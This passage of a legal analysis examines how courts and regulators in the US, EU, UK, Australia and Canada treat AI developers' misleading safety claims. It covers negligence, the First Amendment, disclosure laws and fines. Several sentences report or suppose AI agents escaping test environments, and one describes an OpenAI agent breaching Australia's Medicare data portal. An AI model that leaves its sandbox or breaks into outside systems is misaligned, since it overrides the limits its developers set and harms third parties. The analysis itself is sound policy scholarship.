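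That decision gives the nonprofits a real chance, but each will need records of what it spent, when, and in response to which company. Helping schools deal with a particular chatbot would be better evidence than publishing a report on superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI may have the most trouble showing that it diverted resources, because warning about dangerous AI is its ordinary work. The developers will probably also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that doctors' groups could not create standing by spending money to oppose a drug policy. The ruling does not bind California courts interpreting a state statute, but Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law.

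Accusing the companies of misleading safety claims would have created a different problem. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff alleging fraud under the UCL must have relied on the misleading statements. Groups that have campaigned against AI companies would struggle to show that they relied on those companies' safety claims.

If the nonprofits establish standing, they can ask for an injunction but not damages. No court appears to have ruled in the case by early December.

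### What counts as reasonable care?

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show what a careful developer would have done. A common starting point is the formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, or

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

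Suppose round-the-clock monitoring of a hacking test costs $300,000 and an escape would cost outsiders $50 million. If monitoring cuts the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $500,000, and a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cuts the chance only to 1.5%, it prevents an expected loss of $250,000, and the developer can justify leaving it out. Experts may have no reliable way to tell which figure is right. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, the loss is so large that almost any precaution would be worth its cost, so comparing cost with expected loss is less useful for choosing among precautions.

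It is much easier to judge whether a developer was careful in making a claim than whether it was careful in testing. Asking the security team whether a sentence is true takes almost no effort. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, the developer can say so or make a narrower claim. A court could therefore find a statement careless without deciding how much testing a frontier model needs.

Industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable. Likewise, an AI developer that fails to monitor its tests cannot excuse the failure by showing that its rivals do the same.

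Published safety frameworks could supply part of the missing standard. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed an organization's internal safety rules as evidence of due care, though not as a definition of it. A plaintiff could use a developer's framework in the same way, especially where several companies have independently adopted the same precaution. The incident practices that three federal agencies published in October might carry more weight because no defendant wrote them.

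This use of frameworks has two weaknesses. Frameworks mostly cover severe risks such as weapons and hacking, so they offer little guidance on how to test a chatbot's responses to a distressed teenager. Relying on them could also penalize the most careful companies, since a developer that promised 20 tests and ran 18 would look worse than one that promised five and ran all five. A judge can reduce this unfairness by asking whether the skipped tests were reasonable precautions, not just whether the company had promised them.

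A claim of compliance is easier to defend when the standard is weak. In a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the trial judge in the humane-chicken case saw no basis for suing a producer that had met a certifier's standards merely because somebody thought those standards were "lax." By the same reasoning, a developer that says "we followed our framework" is telling the truth if it did so, however undemanding the framework was. But the developer could still be negligent in how it ran its tests.

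California presumes negligence when someone violates a safety statute, but only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. In *Randi W.*, the California Supreme Court refused to apply this presumption because the child-abuse reporting law did not protect students outside the districts that had failed to report. The owner of a hacked website who sued over a breach of SB 53 would face a similar objection, because lawmakers wrote that statute to prevent catastrophes.

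Developers could make the standard clearer by agreeing on tests and the results that should delay a release. But an agreement to delay would carry its own legal risk. A separate private suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report that Bot Mutiny summarized.

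## Free-speech limits

A developer accused of making a misleading safety claim can invoke the First Amendment's limits on government power over speech. Those limits also apply in private suits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. The strength of the defense depends mainly on whether the statement was commercial speech. The government may ban misleading commercial speech outright. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), it may restrict truthful commercial speech only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and fits that interest reasonably well.

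Noncommercial speech has much stronger protection than commercial speech, even when it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The government can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation. But a law that targets other speech because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, and few laws do. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

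### What counts as commercial speech

The clearest commercial speech proposes a sale. Many safety claims do something else as well, and for mixed speech courts start with *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), about a condom maker that mailed pamphlets on contraception and sexually transmitted disease. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

- whether the speech is an advertisement
- whether it refers to a particular product
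- whether the speaker has an economic motive

No single factor is enough to make speech commercial, and a court can find speech commercial without all three, but the three together strongly support that finding. A company cannot protect a false product claim by tying it to a public debate.

California courts also have their own test, from Justice Kennard's opinion in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). Critics had accused Nike's suppliers of underpaying and abusing workers. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors that the workers were protected from abuse and earned, on average, double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that these statements were false.

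The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements, as alleged, were commercial speech. The court considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was a shoe seller addressing buyers and people likely to influence them, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. Its opinions on globalization kept full protection. The majority reasoned that a company can easily check facts about its own business, and that it will keep speaking because of the profit motive, even if it risks liability for errors.

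In dissent, Justice Chin objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike faced a lawsuit over any factual mistake. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003, as the Cato Institute recounts. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

*Kasky* supports California's suit over OpenAI's testing because an assurance about containment or monitoring describes how a company makes its product, much as Nike's statements did. California would still have to show that OpenAI was trying to promote sales. A blog post for security researchers is weaker evidence of that than a letter to athletic directors, who are major shoe buyers. Chin's objection applies here too, since OpenAI's critics can make mistakes about its laboratory at little legal risk, but OpenAI can check its statements against internal logs that its critics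 can't see.

### Five statements compared

The last column predicts how much protection a court would give each statement if it turned out to be misleading.

| Statement | Advertisement? | About the developer's product? | Economic motive? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription advertisement | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| System card | Usually not | Yes | Partly | Little for factual claims used to sell the model |
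| Research paper | No | Often | Partly | Strong if the data are genuine and the methods disclosed |
| Chief executive's essay on extinction risk | No | Rarely | Possibly | Strong |
| Testimony to a legislature | No | Sometimes | Possibly | Strong, though lying can be a crime |

The system card is the hardest document to classify. It may contain a test score, speculation about whether the model has feelings, and a view on regulation. A court could separate these, as Kennard separated Nike's statements about factory conditions from its views on trade. The developer's best argument is that SB 53 requires it to publish some of the material, and a company obeying a law is not necessarily advertising. That argument gets weaker if the sales team sends the card to customers.

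An essay on extinction risk may raise a company's valuation, but under *Bolger* an economic motive does not by itself make speech commercial. A sales pitch that repeats a factual sentence from the essay is commercial speech, even though the essay is not. The right to petition the government gives testimony additional protection, and courts seldom impose civil liability for lobbying, but a witness who knowingly lies to Congress can still face prosecution.

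The two state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk are vulnerable to free-speech challenges because they cover statements to people who are not customers. A state could easily defend applying its ban to a sales document, but after *Alvarez* it would have more trouble defending its application to an essay. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes the bans easier to defend, but it leaves careless errors punishable. A court might therefore limit the bans to knowing or reckless falsehoods when the speech is noncommercial. No court appears to have considered the question.

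### Scientific conclusions and pomegranate juice

The leading case on research papers, *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), concerned competing lung treatments for premature babies made by ONY and Chiesi. According to Judge Lynch's opinion, Chiesi sponsored a study, and doctors who had consulted for the company published an article associating ONY's product with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. ONY alleged that the article omitted data on how long the babies stayed in the hospital, and that these data would have shown that the babies who received Chiesi's product had a better chance of survival from the start.

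The federal appeals court in New York rejected ONY's claims. It treated conclusions on unsettled scientific questions as closer to opinion than fact, provided the data are not fraudulent and the authors accurately describe their data and methods. Chiesi could also promote the article, because ONY did not allege that the promotional material misstated it.

Suppose a developer publishes a paper concluding that a new training method makes its models less deceptive, and outside researchers think it used the wrong test. *ONY* would probably protect the paper and an accurate summary of it, but it would not protect a developer that secretly deleted the failed runs. The court also assumed that other scientists could check the work and reply, which outsiders often cannot do when the model is unreleased. Tushnet (2013) noted in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act* that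 some of the court's language might limit the ruling to claims made to specialists.

Investors may have more room to sue over scientific opinions. According to the law firm Goodwin, the same appeals court later let investors in the drug company NewLink challenge statements about clinical trials, even if those statements were opinions. The court relied on *Omnicare*, so a developer that shows investors a disputed safety paper cannot assume that *ONY* will protect it.

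In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington held that POM's advertisements were misleading and that the First Amendment did not protect them. POM had claimed that research established that its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It repeatedly promoted a limited heart study without mentioning the contrary results of two later, larger ones. POM could have described its evidence honestly, with a disclaimer about the limits of the research.

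As a remedy, the FTC had ordered POM to have at least two randomized controlled trials before making any disease claim. The court upheld a requirement of one trial but rejected the blanket requirement of two, because requiring a second could keep consumers from learning about a benefit that a single excellent trial had established. The FTC could likewise order a deceptive AI developer to run a relevant test before advertising that its model resists attacks. If the agency demanded two outside audits before every safety claim, it would need to explain why one audit would never be enough.

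### Making a company speak

Unlike a ban on false statements, a disclosure law requires a company to speak, and courts generally treat compelled speech as a regulation of content. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about what a business is selling if they reasonably relate to preventing deception and are not unduly burdensome.

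A requirement to say that a model's 98% score came only from tests in English would easily qualify. A published safety framework is a harder case because there is no advertisement to correct.

Judge Smith's Ninth Circuit opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the main warning for such laws. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for omitting or misrepresenting required information. The state called this a transparency measure, but the court held that the reports probably compelled noncommercial opinions on contested political subjects, even though companies only had to describe policies they already had. The state did not argue that the rules could survive strict scrutiny. In February 2025 it settled and agreed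 not to enforce them.

The month before, the Ninth Circuit had ruled against another California reporting law, which required online platforms to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful content. The court thought the law turned the companies into censors for the state, according to the think tank AEI. But Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, sees signs that the Supreme Court wants to treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would make disclosure laws easier to defend.

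SB 53 has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than the social media law. It requires disclosures about tests and safety procedures, not politics, and lets each developer set its own thresholds. *X Corp.* also left open whether California could make companies disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. But researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a developer could argue that requiring a risk assessment forces it to take a position in that debate.

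SB 53's duty to justify a material change to a framework is probably its most vulnerable part, because the Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's existing policies from its "opinions about and reasons for those policies". The duty to disclose test results is safer because they are closer to plain facts. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a narrower rule could protect the public. If a court struck down some of the disclosure duties, the separate ban on false statements could survive.

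*X Corp.* may also limit *Kasky*. The Ninth Circuit refused to classify speech as commercial merely because it might affect someone's choice of platform. It gave the example of a law requiring a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which some customers would care about. A developer in federal court could cite that example to argue that a safety statement does not become commercial just because some subscribers want a responsible supplier. But *Kasky* also requires a factual claim about the company's own business, made to promote sales.

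### Objections to the FTC's proposal

The FTC's July 2026 proposal on undisclosed ideological steering raised a different problem, because it concerns what models say as well as what companies say about them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the agency that it could not decide whether answers were accurate enough without judging the viewpoints in them. They compared the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a government-approved disclaimer. They also argued that a nonbinding policy can be an unconstitutional restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring book distributors with notices that had no legal force.

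The three groups think the option to disclose the steering makes the problem worse, because a company would have to confess that it had put ideology above accuracy. They would be more comfortable with requiring companies to disclose facts such as training sources or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They think today's benchmarks are too unreliable for mandatory disclosure but could help substantiate developers' voluntary claims.

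ICLE argues that developers exercise editorial judgment when they select training material and set rules for answers, and that users have their own right to receive those answers. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized similar judgment in how social media platforms curate posts. Sayyed is more cautious about the comparison, noting that *Moody* did not decide the status of AI training and that Justice Barrett questioned whether a choice made by a language model is a human being's expression.

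The best reply is that the FTC can compare a company's promise with its product without deciding whether any answer is true. Suppose a developer advertises, "We never train our model to favor a political party," but its training instructions call for favoring one. Those instructions would prove the deception. The critics largely accept this kind of case. ICLE says the FTC may bring careful, fact-specific cases over false marketing, and the three groups approve of the agency's past actions over claims about what AI products could do. Sayyed adds that the agency could avoid the compelled-speech problem by accepting any accurate, factual disclosure.

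This reply does not answer every objection to the proposal. If the FTC relies on an implied promise by the entire industry to give the "best" answer, it has to decide what the best answer would have been. The FTC's examples are also one-sided. Sayyed notes that the agency objects to undisclosed efforts to promote "equity" but exempts some undisclosed safety refusals, though both can keep users from getting what they wanted. These are strong objections to federal supervision of a chatbot's opinions, but they give a developer no defense for lying about a safety test.

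### Enforcement against a company for its views

Officials can violate the First Amendment by using even a valid law to punish a critic. The three groups predicted that the FTC would enforce its policy unequally. They pointed out that Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in February and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" during its dispute with the Pentagon. They said the FTC had taken no action against xAI, whose Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

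To prove retaliation, a company generally has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took action that would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that action. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The company could instead claim selective enforcement, which requires evidence that officials spared similar companies because of their views. That is hard to prove. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), a man who had written to officials to protest draft registration argued that the government was prosecuting only vocal opponents. He lost because he could not show that the government had prosecuted him because of his protest.

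An investigation can be retaliatory even if it never leads to a lawsuit. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a civil investigative demand from Texas's attorney general. He had sent it to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it reported that advertisements on X appeared beside extremist posts. In August 2025 a trial judge also blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, finding it probably retaliatory, and the agency appealed.

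Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation is clearly protected speech, and the FTC's demands for documents and testimony could deter an ordinary speaker. It would be harder to prove that this advocacy prompted the demands. Trump's threat and Ferguson's public criticism of AI firms would help Anthropic, but the FTC would cite its matching demand to OpenAI and the incidents involving Anthropic's models to argue that it would have investigated anyway.

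The Grok incidents mainly concerned offensive or biased answers, which weakens the comparison with xAI. A stronger comparison for Anthropic would be a developer whose models had broken into outside systems but that received no demand. Internal messages showing that officials chose Anthropic because of its politics would change the case. On the public facts, a court would probably let the investigation continue. Even if Anthropic won, the ruling would not make any false safety claim lawful, and a state attorney general without a political motive could still sue over it.

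## Authorities outside the United States

The First Amendment does not bind foreign authorities, and several of them can fine a company for its first misleading claim. The European Union also has a regulator specifically for AI models, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A developer that misinforms the AI Office risks a fine even if no customer saw the information.

### What developers must tell the AI Office

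The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever those companies are based. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes developers that build a model into their own product. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

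The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will
- document how it tested the model and what it found, and hand over the documentation on request
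- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Under the code, they give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and publish at most a summary. Officials can therefore compare a system card with a fuller account. Under SB 53, California officials mostly see what the developer publishes unless they investigate. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties.

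The AI Office could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and have a model withdrawn from the market. It also takes complaints from the public and confidential tips from people who work with AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the office, described its earlier approach as very cooperative.

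The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as the National Law Review notes. It also gave the AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The office can therefore generally supervise ChatGPT as well as the model behind it.

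The office may have too few staff to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, 高 reported.

The Act may not have required OpenAI to report that breach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and does not fit an accidental escape well. The AI Office would have a better argument if OpenAI later sold the same model in Europe, because the code of practice also calls for risk management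 during development.

### When a careless answer brings a fine

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million.

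Suppose the AI Office asks how many times a developer's agents left their test environments last year. The developer answers "three" without searching its older logs, which record 40 escapes. The Commission could fine the company even though its staff believed the answer, because they were negligent. If they had searched competently and missed one escape, a fine would be much harder to justify.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for misleading information that nobody requested. A separate provision, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, punishes misleading information given to national authorities "in reply to a request". Article 101 omits those words, so the Commission could argue that assurances a developer volunteers also count. A developer would answer that Article 101 mentions misleading information directly after formal requests, and that the Commission's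 nonbinding summary refers to "requested information".

The European Commission has punished misleading answers before, under its merger rules. When it reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2017 the Commission found that such matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. It fined the company €110 million, although the false information had not changed its decision to approve the purchase. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not escape a fine by showing that officials would have left its model on the market anyway.

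Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 101.

### False claims to European consumers

The AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's ban on false public statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer answers the AI Office honestly but lies in an advertisement, the main remedy is consumer law, which the Act leaves in place. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices that mislead the average consumer and are likely to change that consumer's decision about a product, such as whether to buy it. National authorities and courts enforce the directive.

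A trader can violate the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive by making a misleading claim, even if it sincerely believed the claim and took care to check it. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it, but the hotels had broken their contractual promise of exclusivity. The Court of Justice held that if a statement meets the directive's test for a misleading practice, a court does not have to ask whether the trader also failed to take proper care. A developer could therefore violate the directive by repeating an outside evaluator's false assurance, even if the developer had no reason to doubt it.

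National authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. This has much the same effect as the FTC's substantiation rule. Unlike the FTC Act, the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. A hospital that buys an AI agent because of a false safety claim would have to rely on contract law or the separate rules on advertising to businesses.

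The size of the fine depends on the country. When several national authorities act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation in June 2025 into the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could produce hallucinations. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from omitting important information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Someone choosing a chatbot for medical or financial questions needs to know that it may invent answers.

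DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to find, including by giving them in Italian. The authority made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case. It did not find a violation or impose a fine, but DeepSeek could be fined up to €10 million if it breaks them.

Italy got a quick improvement without having to measure how often the chatbot was wrong, whereas the FTC would have found it harder to bring a case over an omission alone. But every chatbot hallucinates, and a company can easily add a general warning, which would not correct a false claim about a safety test.

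### The United Kingdom

Since April 2025, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The company can appeal to a court. Before April 2025, the CMA had to ask a court to stop the practice, and the court could not impose a fine.

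The UK's legal test still resembles the EU's. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to show that a claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, but not that the company meant to mislead. A false claim about teen accounts is more likely to meet this test than a misleading biological-risk rating, which may not affect any customer's choice. The CMA can demand internal documents and fine a company for withholding them or giving false answers. Its first investigations under its new powers concerned online pricing, and it does not appear to have acted against an AI developer over a safety claim.

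The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body, handles smaller disputes. It enforces the advertising industry's own code, which requires companies to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The code covers marketing on a company's own website and marketing to other businesses, so the ASA can consider some claims that fall outside UK consumer law. It can publish its ruling and tell a company to withdraw an advertisement, but it cannot fine the company. If the company refuses to comply, the ASA can refer it to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. The code would not usually cover a research paper or a letter to a minister.

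The AI Security Institute, a government research body, knows the most about frontier models but has no enforcement powers. It tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot demand access, fine a company or order a correction. Its findings could still give the CMA strong evidence that a claim was false, for example if a developer advertised that its safeguards had never failed when the institute had already broken them.

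### Australia

Australia's consumer law is unusually broad. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce", whether or not the person misled is a consumer. Businesses can sue under it, and it does not require proof of intent or carelessness. The section clearly covers a false assurance to a corporate customer. It probably does not cover a chief executive's essay on human extinction, because the essay discusses public affairs and is not part of a commercial dealing.

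The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) cannot get a fine for breach of Section 18 alone. It has to prove a violation of a more specific ban, such as the one on false claims about the quality or performance of goods and services. A court can then order a company to pay A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot calculate the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the violation instead.

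A false statement can lead to a penalty even if it was made only to officials. In 2019 a court ordered Volkswagen to pay A$125 million for making false statements about diesel emissions to the Australian government while seeking approval to import cars. An AI developer that gave officials false test results to win a government contract could face a similar case.

Australian law also covers careless promises, which California's law of negligent misrepresentation does not. A statement about the future is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence of those grounds. If a developer promised, "An outside auditor will approve every model we release," without having looked for an auditor, the promise would probably be misleading from the day the developer made it.

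In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach did not by itself involve a misleading claim, but Australian courts can treat silence as misleading when someone reasonably expected to be told the truth. The operator of a breached health database has a good argument that it expected this. The ACCC would still have to show that OpenAI's silence occurred in trade or commerce. It would have an easier case if OpenAI had assured Australian customers during those three months that its agents stayed within their limits. The ACCC does not appear to have brought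 a case.

The breach has had more effect on policy. In December 2025 the Australian government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI statute. Information Age reported that by November 2026 the government was planning a crackdown. A duty to report incidents would address the three-month delay more directly than consumer law, which mostly concerns what a company says.

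### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge suit

Canada's Competition Act has a rule that suits AI safety claims well. A company may not make a claim to the public about a product's performance unless it has done an "adequate and proper test" first, and the company must prove that it did. Rogers, a telephone company, advertised that its Chatr service dropped fewer calls than new competitors did. An Ontario court found in 2013 that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had not tested it properly in some cities before advertising there. The court later ordered Rogers to pay C$500,000.

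The Competition Bureau can seek much larger penalties from a court or the Competition Tribunal, including up to 3% of worldwide revenue if the benefit of the violation cannot reasonably be calculated. A company that proves it exercised due diligence avoids the penalty and faces at most a corrective order.

In September 2026, British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco over a mass shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed eight people, most of them children at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in 2025 after its staff flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened a second one. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

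Safety claims are part of British Columbia's complaint against OpenAI but not its main subject. The province alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and said it protected minors and the public from known dangers, when the protections were "inadequate and unenforced". TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes two legal theories, unsafe design and negligence, neither of which requires proof that a statement misled anyone. The province wants compensation for its costs, including the cost of a replacement school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles threats of violence.

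The province would struggle to build a deception case on these facts. The attack could harm people who had never used ChatGPT or read anything about it, and the province's main argument is that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The safety claims are more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger and had taken on responsibility for controlling it. They would matter more if the province could show that officials had relied on them, for example by deciding that a law requiring AI companies to report threats was unnecessary.

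Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, has compared the province's suit against OpenAI to its litigation against opioid manufacturers, according to Lee in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. In both cases the province wants to recover public costs. But the opioid litigation relies heavily on allegations of false marketing, while the OpenAI suit focuses on a failure to warn. Lee, a lawyer writing before the province filed, noted that no Canadian court had decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn. She argued that British Columbia could act faster by passing a law requiring companies to report threats.

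The court may first have to decide where to hear the dispute. OpenAI had already asked it to send the victims' and families' suits to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in British Columbia, where the California court cannot compel it (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Sharma answered that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police. No court appears to have ruled on the province's allegations.

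### How these powers compare with US law

The table compares the main authorities' powers over a misleading safety claim.

| Authority | Must the claim be likely to affect a consumer? | Fine for a first violation? | Can it get internal test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, and it can test the model |
| Italian competition authority | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes |
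| UK CMA | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Australia's ACCC | No, but fines require a more specific violation | Yes, from a court | Yes |
| Canada's Competition Bureau | It must be a public claim promoting a product or business | Yes, from a court or tribunal, unless the company was diligent | Yes, with a court order |
| US FTC | Yes | Generally no | Yes, though a court may have to enforce the demand |

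The FTC has the weakest power to fine among these authorities, though several US states can seek penalties for a first violation. The difference between the FTC and the CMA matters most for a careless but sincere developer, which the CMA could fine immediately.

Like the FTC, Italy and the UK require an effect on consumers. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's rule on misleading information does. The EU's maximum fine rises with the developer's turnover, and for a developer with €40 billion in turnover, it is roughly a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

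All six authorities can obtain test results, but most need a reason to open an investigation first. The AI Office routinely receives risk reports from the code's signatories, so it could notice a false claim before anyone complained. It may not share everything it learns, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An Italian official investigating an advertisement might therefore have to ask the developer for a test report that the AI Office already has.
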